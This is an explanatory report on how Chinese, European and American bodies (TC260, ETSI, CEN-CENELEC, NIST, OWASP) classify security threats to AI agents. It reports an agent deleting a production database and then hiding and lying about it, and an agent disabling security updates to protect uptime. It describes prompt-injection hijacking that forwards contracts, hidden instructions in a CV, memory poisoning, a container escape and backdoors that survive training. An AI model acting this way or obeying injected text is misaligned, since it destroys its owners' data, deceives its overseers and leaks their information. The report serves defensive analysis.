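# How Chinese, European and American bodies classify security threats to AI agents

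## AI agents, security threats and the bodies that list them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction at each step. Tricking a chatbot produces a bad answer, but tricking an agent may lead it to send mail, delete files or approve a payment, because the agent holds the logins for those jobs. Standards bodies and practitioner groups in China, Europe and the United States have published lists of the ways an agent can be attacked or go wrong. The main publishers are TC260, a Chinese standards committee; ETSI and CEN-CENELEC in Europe; NIST, an agency of the US government; and OWASP, an international non-profit. Their lists overlap a good deal, but they are organized by different rules and differ greatly in legal force.

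The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, gives a loose working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. In May 2026 the Chinese government defined an agent as an intelligent system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision, interaction and execution, as quoted in Legal Daily's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), an article on security duties. Read literally, the Chinese definition requires memory but not a language model, and the developers' description requires tools but not memory, though most products on the market fit both.

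### The parts of an office agent

A firm might give an office manager an AI agent that reads the manager's mail, opens files on a shared drive, keeps notes between sessions, calls outside services such as a travel site, and passes invoices to a second agent that handles payments.

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces more text. Some of its output is an answer for the manager, and some is a request to use a tool, meaning any program, account or service that the agent can call. Ordinary software around the model, usually called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives on its next turn. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

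The instructions come from the developer, who writes standing rules, and the manager, who types the day's request. Memory is whatever the agent stores and reads again in later steps or sessions. Permissions are what the accounts behind the tools allow, and firms often set them too broadly. ASD's ACSC, the cyber security centre of Australia's signals intelligence agency, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Both appear in *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance from six Australian, American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May.

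Outside text enters this system at many places besides the inbox. A file on the shared drive may come from a supplier. The model also processes web pages, replies from the travel site, messages from the second agent and short descriptions of what each tool is for. ASD's ACSC warns that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. For these descriptions, the agent depends on its supply chain, meaning the models, data, code, plug-ins and services that other people provide.

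The agent acts by sending mail, changing files, calling outside services and messaging the payment agent. Its notes are both an output and an input, because a sentence that a stranger plants on Monday can be saved to memory and read back on Thursday with nothing to mark its origin. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as memory poisoning. Trust between agents lets an attack spread further. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC, other agents have come to rely on a procurement agent with broad access to finance and email. An attacker who compromises a single low-risk tool in its workflow gains all of that access and can alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action ran under a trusted identity.

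### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the system, and indirect when it arrives in material that the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The article explains the problem by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack.

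In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a value such as a surname. Parameterised queries prevent the attack. The program fixes the command in advance and leaves a blank, and whatever the visitor types can only fill that blank. This works because a database engine processes commands and values differently.

A language model has no such division. It receives the developer's rules, the manager's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, and computes a likely next token from the whole. Developers can put marks around the email, train the model to give priority to the developer's text, or screen for attacks. These measures make an attack harder but don't create a firm boundary. Blocking known phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can reword an order endlessly. David C thinks there is a good chance that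 nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection, and prefers to treat it as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a person tricks a program into using privileges that the person lacks. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", unlike ordinary confused deputies, which programmers can repair.

Agent hijacking is the use of prompt injection to make an agent carry out the attacker's task with its owner's permissions. For example, a stranger could send an email with instructions hidden in white text on a white background. When the manager asks the office agent to summarize the morning's mail, the harness fetches the email and adds it to the model's input. The model then requests a search of the mailbox for contracts and asks to forward them to an outside address. The contracts are sent because the harness receives a well-formed request from its own model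 and the mail server accepts the valid login.

The Frontier Model Forum uses a similar case and points out that the theft requires three things together, which some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them stops this attack, but an office agent is much less useful if it cannot read strangers' mail, see the files or send a reply.

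Another approach accepts that the model can be confused and limits the actions it can trigger. In CaMeL, a design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the system turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and enforces security policies. A line in the stranger's email might still corrupt the summary, but it could not add a forwarding step. This is consistent with David C's pessimism about models, because the guarantee comes from the interpreter. That guarantee is only as good as the policies the interpreter enforces.

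### Threats, vulnerabilities, risks and controls

Security specialists distinguish between threats, vulnerabilities, risks and controls. A threat is something that could cause harm, in this case a stranger who wants the firm's contracts and sends the email. A vulnerability is a weakness that the threat uses. Here, the model has no boundary between data and instructions, and the firm has given the agent access to the whole mailbox. Risk is the likelihood and size of the harm. The same email would do little harm if the agent could send mail only within the firm. A control is a measure against the harm, such as a list of approved recipients. Because nobody knows how to give the model a boundary between data and instructions, many controls for agents aim to make an attack less likely or less damaging.

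Published guidance often uses these terms more loosely. ASD's ACSC lists "privilege compromise" under privilege risks and describes it as an attack, but defines it as an agent gaining more access than its function needs. That can result from a careless setting, without an attacker, so by the definitions above it is a vulnerability. Such inconsistencies do little harm within one document, but they matter when comparing two lists, because ten weaknesses and ten attacks do not match one to one.

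Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend, can cause harm without an attacker. In an example from ASD's ACSC, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid reboots. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term more broadly, for any consequential action outside the intended scope, including one caused by a prompt injection. The bodies differ on whether misalignment in the narrow sense belongs on a list of security threats.

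A threat taxonomy is a set of named threat categories and a rule for sorting cases into them. There are at least five such rules, and each puts the case of the stolen contracts in a different category.

| Sorting rule | Typical categories | Place of the stolen contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | stealing information, disrupting a service, misusing a system | stealing information |
| Component | model, memory, tools, permissions, messages between agents | the model that followed the email, or the mail tool that sent the files |
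| Life-cycle stage | design, development, deployment, operation | operation, when the theft happened, or design, when someone chose the permissions |
| Responsible party | developer, tool provider, deployer, user | the deployer who set up the access, or the developer of the model |
| Harm | loss of confidentiality, financial loss, physical injury | loss of confidentiality |

Each sorting rule has a weakness. A list sorted by the attacker's aim has no natural place for the uptime agent, because that case had no attacker. A list sorted by harm groups the white-text email with a stolen laptop, although the defences against them have little in common. Sorting by component or by stage helps an engineer find what to repair, but many cases must be entered twice.

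In practice, these bodies combine classification rules. ASD's ACSC groups risks by where they arise (privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, accountability) and its recommendations by life-cycle stage, noting at each stage whether they are for developers, vendors or operators. The Frontier Model Forum groups controls by system layer and duties by party. Among the main schemes, NIST's classifies mainly by the attacker's aim, ETSI's by the life cycle, and TC260's by the source of the risk and the stage of use.

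### The five bodies

TC260 is China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. According to SESEC (2024), an EU-funded project that follows Chinese standardisation, it works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Standardization Administration and the industry ministry, and its chairman in 2024 was a vice-administrator of the Cyberspace Administration. Working groups of companies, institutes and agencies draft its national standards. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) counted more than 400 of these standards by April 2026. TC260's secretariat also issues practice guides and technical reports.

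ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is an independent association whose members include companies, public bodies and research organisations from Europe and elsewhere. Experts from these members draft its documents in technical committees, one of which deals with securing AI. ETSI publishes technical reports, which provide information, and technical specifications and European standards, which set requirements.

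CEN and CENELEC are two associations that work closely together. CENELEC covers electrical matters, and CEN covers most others. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of European countries, such as Germany's DIN. These members nominate experts, who write the drafts in joint committees. The main product is the European standard, which every member must adopt as a national standard.

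The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce. Its staff draft reports, guidelines and frameworks, and usually invite public comment on them. NIST does not regulate companies, but federal agencies must follow some of its standards.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that began in 2001 and incorporated in the United States in 2004. Volunteers write its free guides and ranked lists, and by its own count it has more than 250 local chapters worldwide. Members elect its seven-person Global Board. OWASP does not speak for the US government, so grouping it with NIST as "American" describes little more than its origin. The six government agencies behind the joint guidance recommend OWASP's agent threat lists to anyone planning a deployment.

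Companies and experts also take part in bodies outside their home region. SESEC noted that TC260's working group on AI security, new in spring 2026, had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Dell and Siemens. The agenda that SESEC (2026) published for the same week of meetings lists Li Tieyan as a speaker. He is both Huawei's chief AI security expert and a vice chair of ETSI's committee on securing AI.

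### Degrees of legal force

Most of these documents are voluntary guidance, including OWASP's lists, NIST's reports on AI, ETSI's technical specifications and TC260's practice guides. A company may ignore them without breaking any law, unless a contract or a regulator requires it to follow one.

A harmonised standard has more force. The European Commission requests it from CEN, CENELEC or ETSI and, once it accepts the finished text, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. This matters in conformity assessment, where either the maker declares or an outside body checks that a product meets a standard or a law. The standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show compliance without the presumption.

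China's national standards are either mandatory (coded GB) or recommended (coded GB/T). SESEC's *SAC/TC260 Standards List* (2026) includes both kinds, such as the mandatory GB 46864-2025, on wiping information from electronic products, and the recommended GB/T 47020-2026, on a data format for software component lists. The NPC Standing Committee's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) prohibits making, selling, importing or providing a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. A company that does so faces civil liability, an entry in its credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution. Recommended standards can also create liability, because companies must announce which standards they apply and are liable if their products fall short of one they have announced.

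Committees such as TC260 draft recommended standards, whereas a government department takes charge of a mandatory standard and may entrust the drafting to a committee. On 27 June 2026 国家标准委 (2026), the national standardisation administration, approved a project for a mandatory standard on the basic security of agent applications. The office of the central cyberspace commission is in charge, TC260 is responsible for the technical work, and the drafters are China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency centre. The project is scheduled to take 18 months, until the end of 2027, so the standard was not yet binding in December 2026. In April, SESEC had recorded objections that the technology was immature, that binding rules might come too early and hold back innovation, and that the meaning of "agent" was still unclear.

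## OWASP: lists ranked by practitioners

Auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's voluntary lists as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents. OWASP publishes two short lists for AI. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, which dates from 2023, covers software built on large language models (LLMs). The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released on 9 December 2025, covers agents. A longer catalogue of threats and a scoring system, AIVSS, support the lists.

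### How OWASP makes a list

Both lists come from OWASP's GenAI Security Project. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) credits hundreds of contributors to the agentic list and a review board with members from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Oracle and the Alan Turing Institute. Apostol Vassilev, who leads NIST's work on attacks against AI, also sits on the board. Airbus, JPMorgan and two British bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the financial regulator, took part in the public consultation, according to *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), slides by one of the list's leaders.

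Many of these people work for companies that sell security. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and the review board member Michael Bargury co-founded Zenity, which sells protection for agents. Companies can also sponsor the project, and OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors in September, including F5 and WitnessAI. There is no evidence that a sponsor has bought a place in a ranking. Still, people who defend agents for a living see some kinds of attacks more than others, and their votes probably reflect that.

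Until 2026, the order of the LLM list rested on practitioners' judgment alone. For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. It built software classifiers to sort them, and 6,639 incidents (86%) had enough detail to be sorted. Practitioners' votes count for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data shouldn't overturn the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. The incidents can still move an entry by a tier when they differ widely from the votes.

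The practitioner vote and the incident counts differed most over prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but on incident counts alone it would have missed the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare, or if the classifiers recorded an injection that leaked data as a data leak.

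Misinformation, meaning false output that a person or program relies on, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, thinks the vote shows what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. A rank on the LLM list therefore indicates priority, not an attack's frequency or expected cost.

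### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

Sotiropoulos says the agentic list draws on both real incidents and expert views. Its entries have codes from ASI01 to ASI10, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.

| Entry | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker hides instructions in an email, document or other text, and the agent adopts them as its goal. |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, for example by treating valid records as "old" and deleting them. |
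| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or reuses credentials that give it more authority than its task requires. |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads an outside tool, prompt or other component while running, and a tampered component changes its behaviour. |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code because of text that an attacker supplied. |
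| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false information in the agent's memory or working text, and the agent relies on it later. |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents that do not check who sent them. |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One agent's error or corrupted output triggers actions by other agents, which multiply the damage. |
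| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves a harmful action because the agent's explanation sounds reliable. |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own after an attack, a fault or gradual drift. |

OWASP's example for ASI01 is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that works like the contract theft in the first section. In Sotiropoulos's version, the hidden request is for the full conversation and earlier attachments, and the employee who asks for a summary doesn't have to click on anything.

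In the example for ASI05, Auto-GPT, an early agent, visits a web page that tells it to download and run a script. Auto-GPT runs the script in a container, a sealed-off environment on the host computer, but the script exploits faulty settings to escape and run on the host itself. In the example for ASI06, an attacker gets crafted text into the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, and the model still gives wrong answers based on it weeks later.

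ASI10 includes a case without an attacker. A coding agent from the company Replit invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. According to Replit's chief executive, the agent then "hid it and lied about it". By the definitions in the first section, this looks more like misalignment or malfunction than an attack. An ASI08 incident can also start without an attacker, as when a monitoring agent mistakes normal traffic for an attack and other agents respond by shutting down the network.

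Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten entries "are not theoretical risks". Their launch statement gives a named incident for six of them, though the Auto-GPT case is a demonstration by a security firm, Positive Security. For the other four (ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09), Sotiropoulos's slides illustrate the mechanism with scenarios, such as a finance clerk who approves a fraudulent payment because the agent reports that it has checked the policy. The evidence is therefore stronger for injected instructions and poisoned memory than for forged messages between agents, perhaps because few firms were running large groups of agents in 2025.

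### What changed in the 2026 LLM list

The third edition of the LLM list came out on 3 August 2026, according to its download page (OWASP, 2026). It kept the ten categories of the 2025 edition but renamed one and changed the rank of eight. The table draws on Respan and on *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by Invicti, which makes security-testing software.

| 2026 rank | Category | 2025 rank | Change in scope |
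|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Adds instructions in images and audio |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Counts logs, tool requests and response times as possible leaks |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Refers readers to the agentic list |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Adds model files that are not what they claim to be |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Adds retraining that strips out safety behaviour |
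| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Concentrates on requests that cost the attacker little and the victim a lot |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Adds wrong output that leads to a wrong action |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | Covers all hidden text given to the model, including tool descriptions |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | None |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Adds insecure code from AI assistants |

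Vectors and embeddings are the numerical codes that let a system search documents by meaning. An attacker who can influence the search can choose what the model reads. Improper Output Handling covers software that uses a model's output without checking it, for instance by running it as code in a browser. This category fell furthest in the ranking, though its scope grew. Patel thinks it fell because the risks above it became more urgent.

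Several of the changes come from the spread of agents. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including repeated calls to the model and to outside services. A limit on the number of requests is a weak defence if each request can be very expensive, so Cohen recommends budgets for each user and limits on an agent's steps. Agents have also changed the risk from misinformation. In an example from Invicti, a user can ignore a software flaw that a chatbot invents, but an agent might report the flaw as critical and waste three hours of an engineer's time.

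OWASP did not add categories for new attacks. According to Respan, OWASP's reason was that thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain. Between 2023 and 2025, OWASP had already merged or split some older entries, such as model theft, which became part of Unbounded Consumption. The codes follow the ranks, so the same code can refer to different risks in different editions. LLM06 was Excessive Agency in 2025 and is Unbounded Consumption in 2026, so a test result marked "LLM06" is ambiguous without a year.

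The 2026 edition also distinguishes the two lists. The LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application. The agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools to call, memory between sessions and effects on other systems. A program that uses a model to sort incoming mail by subject falls under the LLM list, while the office agent falls mainly under the agentic one. OWASP accepts that many incidents are borderline and advises reading both lists. The lists do overlap, since Excessive Agency, now third on the LLM list, is about models that act.

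### Excessive agency and least agency

Excessive Agency is a vulnerability in the strict sense used in the first section. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the output. Whether the cause is an attacker's email or the model's own mistake, the weakness is that the system around the model allowed the action.

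OWASP traces excessive agency to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Respan gives an example of each. An add-on has excessive functionality if it only needs to read a mailbox but can also send mail. A connection has excessive permissions if it is meant for reading a database but uses an account that can change and delete records. A system has excessive autonomy if it carries out a high-impact action without asking anyone to confirm it.

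Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third because both the votes and the incidents supported a higher rank. The rise also fits a change in OWASP's thinking about prompt injection. Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the list began, prompt injection seemed about as avoidable as SQL injection. Wilson now regards it as unavoidable, a view close to David C's. The 2026 edition accordingly advises readers to assume that an attacker will fool the model, and to build the system so that "nothing important breaks".

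OWASP calls its principle for agents least agency. It extends an older principle, least privilege, which limits what an account can reach, by also limiting what the agent may decide alone. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes least agency as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. ThreatLocker, a security company, stresses avoiding autonomy where it adds no value. The office agent might need access to the payment system, for example, but an ordinary program could match invoices to orders, and a person could approve each payment.

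Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects that restricting agents leaves them less able to find and repair their own security gaps. "The cure for excessive agency is more agency", Maccherone told ReversingLabs, provided it is aimed at the right thing. Maccherone favors detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. This could work well for faults that a system can reverse, such as a bad configuration, but it would do little for the stolen contracts, because no later repair can recall them. Requiring approval has a weakness too, because a person who trusts the agent's summary may approve a harmful payment, a risk OWASP lists as ASI09.

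### The longer catalogue and the AIVSS score

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications builds on the catalogue *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, part of a series that OWASP has published since February 2025. Version 1.0 of the catalogue listed fifteen threats, T1 to T15, according to Iternal's *CISO Field Guide* (2026), a vendor's handbook for heads of security. T1 is memory poisoning, T2 is tool misuse, and T6 covers attacks on an agent's reasoning. The list has since grown to T17. OWASP released version 1.1 together with the Top 10 to align the two.

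HUMAN Security, a company that detects automated traffic, describes the catalogue as covering the whole attack surface and the Top 10 as a selection of risks that already cause incidents. A team designing an agent would therefore work through the catalogue's T codes, and a manager deciding where to start would look at the Top 10's ASI codes. The two lists are numbered differently, so memory poisoning is T1 in the catalogue and ASI06 in the Top 10.

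AIVSS, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, is for rating a particular flaw in a particular agent. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. It starts from CVSS, the security industry's usual scale for software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. OWASP treats the CVSS score as a floor and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities:

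AIVSS score = CVSS score + agentic uplift

The full calculation also includes a threat multiplier in the uplift and a mitigation factor in the final equation. OWASP's example is an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous even in a passive reporting tool, but the uplift moves it from "high" to "critical" in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

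OWASP requires version 4.0 of CVSS because that version scores damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems. Agents make damage to other systems more likely. The uplift depends on ten factors, each of which an assessor scores as 0, 0.5 or 1. The office agent might receive the following scores.

| Factor | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Sends real mail without approval | 1 |
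| Tools | Can read and write, but only in office systems | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary sentences direct its actions | 1 |
| Context | Uses a limited range of signals from its surroundings | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | May act differently on the same request, with weak safeguards | 1 |
| Opacity | Keeps partial logs | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps notes between sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Always uses the same account | 0 |
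| Multi-agent interaction | Works with one known agent | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Cannot change its own settings | 0 |

The scores add up to 6 out of 10. If the firm required a person to approve every action, autonomy would fall to 0. If it also deleted the notes after each session, persistence would fall to 0.5 and the total to 4.5. Both changes would reduce the damage that a fooled model could do, though neither would repair the model. Least agency therefore lowers an AIVSS score, but it might not affect an ordinary CVSS score for the same flaw.

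Assessors could reasonably disagree about some factors. For example, the rubric gives tools 0.5 if the firm has "heavily scoped" them and 1 if they are broad and powerful, such as tools for cloud or database administration. Access to an entire mailbox is somewhere in between.

OWASP warns against over-interpreting the decimals in scores. It treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical, but 6.8 and 7.2 call for different responses because they fall in different severity bands. It also tells assessors not to average scores across several flaws, because an increase from 5 to 6 does not represent the same increase in harm as one from 9 to 10.

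### Overlapping entries and disputed ranks

The agentic list does not sort threats by a single rule. Goal Hijack is a cause, Tool Misuse a means and Cascading Failures an effect, and one attack can involve all three. TechRepublic describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures and finally to misplaced human trust.

The theft of the contracts belongs under ASI01 because the email changed the agent's goal, and under ASI02 because the agent used its mail tool to send them. It arguably belongs under ASI03 too, since the firm gave the agent access to the whole mailbox. Sotiropoulos's short definitions of ASI01 and ASI02 both list data theft, manipulated output and hijacked workflows as results, so the results hardly distinguish the two entries.

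OWASP knows about the overlap. The AIVSS document has its own list of ten agent risks, with similar overlaps, and calls some repetition "intentional". It explains that agents consist of connected parts, so tool misuse, goal manipulation and access violations often reinforce each other, and real cases share the same underlying causes. This is a good reason for engineers, because they can stop an attack at several points in a chain of events, and a list with only one entry for the whole chain would hide most of those points.

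The overlap is more of a problem for counting, because two analysts could file the same theft under different entries and report different trends. The overlap could also affect OWASP's own rankings. Classified incidents now supply a quarter of the weight in the LLM list, and an injection that causes a leak fits both of that list's top two categories.

The ranks are unstable. The AIVSS document lists its ten risks from most to least severe, as experts judged them. Tool misuse comes first, cascading failures third, and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions last. In the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published about three months earlier, Goal Hijack comes first and Cascading Failures eighth. The two groups of experts overlap, since Bargury co-leads AIVSS and sat on the Top 10's review board. Such a large difference suggests that the order depends heavily on who votes and exactly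 what they are asked.

Which entries matter most also depends on the kind of agent. For an assistant built into a product, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, Sotiropoulos's slides highlight Goal Hijack, Memory and Context Poisoning, and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. For a network of agents spread across several organisations, the slides start with insecure communication and cascading failures, and omit Goal Hijack.

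## NIST: attacks sorted by the attacker's aim and access

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's main list of attacks on AI, sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker wants and what the attacker can access, and does not rank them. It draws on research papers and conversations with experts, and NIST published it in March 2025 as AI 100-2 E2025. Its six authors came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security.

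Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data. Vassilev and colleagues leave out ordinary hacking, such as breaking into the server that hosts a model, because older cybersecurity taxonomies cover it. They also leave out failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy. This second exclusion became awkward once NIST began to address agents.

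### The five axes

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's aim, capabilities and knowledge. Systems are either predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, or generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. An agent built on a language model counts as generative AI. Attacks occur either during training or during deployment, when people use the finished model.

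The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know everything about the model, to "black-box", where they know little or nothing and use the system as any customer would. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. White-box attacks are mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case.

For generative AI, the index of attacks has five groups.

| Group | What the attacker wants | Attack classes |
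|---|---|---|
| Availability violations | To stop other people from using the system | Data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, direct prompt injection |
| Integrity violations | To make the system produce output that suits the attacker | Data poisoning, indirect and direct prompt injection, backdoor poisoning, targeted poisoning, misaligned outputs |
| Privacy compromises | To obtain restricted information | Indirect and direct prompt injection, backdoor poisoning, membership inference, prompt extraction, leaks from user interactions, training data attacks, data extraction, compromising connected resources |
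| Misuse violations | To get around limits that the owner put on the system | Direct prompt injection |
| Supply chain attacks | Any of these aims | Model poisoning |

The index has twenty entries but thirteen distinct classes, because attackers can use one technique for several aims. Direct prompt injection, for example, appears in four of the five groups. Supply chain attacks do not fit the sorting rule, since they are named for the attacker's route, not the aim. "Misaligned outputs" are outputs that an attacker has manipulated for a purpose, so the term is largely unrelated to misalignment as the first section defined it.

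In the generative part of the index, each class of attack has one code wherever it appears. Indirect prompt injection, for example, is always NISTAML.015. Unlike OWASP's codes, these do not depend on rank, so they need not change in a new edition. In the predictive part, however, model poisoning has three codes, one for each group in which it appears. The main text also gives codes .016 and .017 to attacks on availability that are missing from the index. In June 2025, NIST acknowledged an error on the index's first page but left the correction for a later revision, according to the web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report.

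An attacker's capabilities are the kinds of access that the attacker has. For generative AI there are four:

- **Training data control.** The attacker can add or change material from which the model learns. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a few of the domains and replace the pages. The trained model might then behave normally until someone types a particular word.
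- **Model control.** The attacker can change the model itself, for instance by offering other developers a model with a hidden backdoor. Researchers have found backdoors that survive further training, including safety training.
- **Query access.** The attacker can type into the system. This is enough for a jailbreak, which gets a model to produce forbidden content, and for stealing a developer's hidden instructions. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of the instructions for some combinations of model and data.
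- **Resource control.** The attacker can change something that the model will read while working, such as a web page or an email. This is the access needed for indirect prompt injection. An injected email could even tell an assistant to send similar emails to all of the user's contacts, and so spread like a worm.

The user is the attacker in a direct attack, which relies on query access, but is often the victim in an indirect attack, which relies on resource control.

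### Sorting the stolen contracts

In the first section, a stranger's email made an office agent send a firm's contracts to an outside address. On NIST's axes, the case looks like this:

1. The system is generative AI, because a language model chooses the actions.
2. The stage is deployment, because the attacker did nothing to the model's training.
3. The aim is a privacy compromise, because the attacker wants restricted documents.
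4. The access is resource control. The attacker never uses the agent, but writes something that it will read.
5. The knowledge is probably black-box. The attacker needs only to guess that an AI system reads the manager's mail.

Under NIST's scheme, the attack counts as indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) in the privacy group, and more specifically as compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039). Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the narrower class with an almost identical case, in which an email assistant forwards messages to the attacker's inbox.

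Classifying the theft of the contracts by the attacker's aim is the least certain step. Vassilev and colleagues put agent hijacking under integrity violations, and the theft is also a hijacking. They describe a similar attack as "a blend of integrity and privacy attacks", so two careful analysts could put the theft in different groups, as they could with OWASP's ASI01 and ASI02.

Small changes to the email would also put the attack in a different category. If the email told the agent to work through a long, pointless task before answering, the attack would be an availability violation. If it told the agent to leave a supplier's late deliveries out of a summary, the attack would be an integrity violation. All of these emails exploit the model's inability to separate data from instructions, so knowing the attacker's aim does little to help an engineer repair the model. It is more useful for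 limiting the damage. For example, a ban on mail to unknown addresses would stop the theft but not the false summary.

None of the axes covers the agent's permissions. The email would get the same codes whether the agent could read one folder or the whole mailbox, although access to the whole mailbox is much riskier. OWASP classifies excessive permissions under Excessive Agency, and the AIVSS score partly accounts for them.

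Vassilev and colleagues devote two paragraphs to agents. They explain that agents are vulnerable to many of the attacks on generative AI, and that tools increase the possible harm because a hijacked agent can run code or send data out. They mention that some agents have memory, but the index has no class for memory poisoning, which OWASP lists as ASI06. They also describe security research on agents as "still in its early stages", which was fair in March 2025.

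NIST's advice on defence resembles OWASP's later position. No one has proved mathematically that the machine-learning methods in common use are secure, so developers adopt defences because they seem to work. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers plan for some prompt injections to succeed, for example by using several models with different permissions.

### The January 2026 request for information

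NIST addressed agents directly in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 8 January. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, issued the request, and comments closed on 9 March. Its 24 questions ranged from the threats particular to agents to ways of undoing an agent's unwanted actions.

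The request set aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as a faulty login system, and divided the remaining risks into three groups:

1. Attacks during training or use, when a model may meet hostile data (as in indirect prompt injection) or when data poisoning may compromise it.
2. Models with "intentionally placed backdoors".
3. "Uncompromised models" whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity. NIST gives the examples of misaligned objectives and specification gaming, in which a model meets the letter of a goal but not its purpose.

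This division sorts threats by their source rather than by the attacker's aim. The boundary between the first two groups is unclear because data poisoning is a common way to plant a backdoor. NIST may have meant a supplier who deliberately builds a backdoor into a model, but the request does not explain the difference.

The third group is the larger change. The 2025 taxonomy does not cover the first section's example of an agent that turns off security updates to maximise uptime, because nobody attacked the agent. The request treats such an agent as a security risk because it can harm a system, although whether misalignment belongs under security is disputed.

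In other ways the request was narrower than the taxonomy. NIST asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It did not want general comments on chatbots or on people using agents for cyberattacks, a subject it covers in separate guidelines on misuse.

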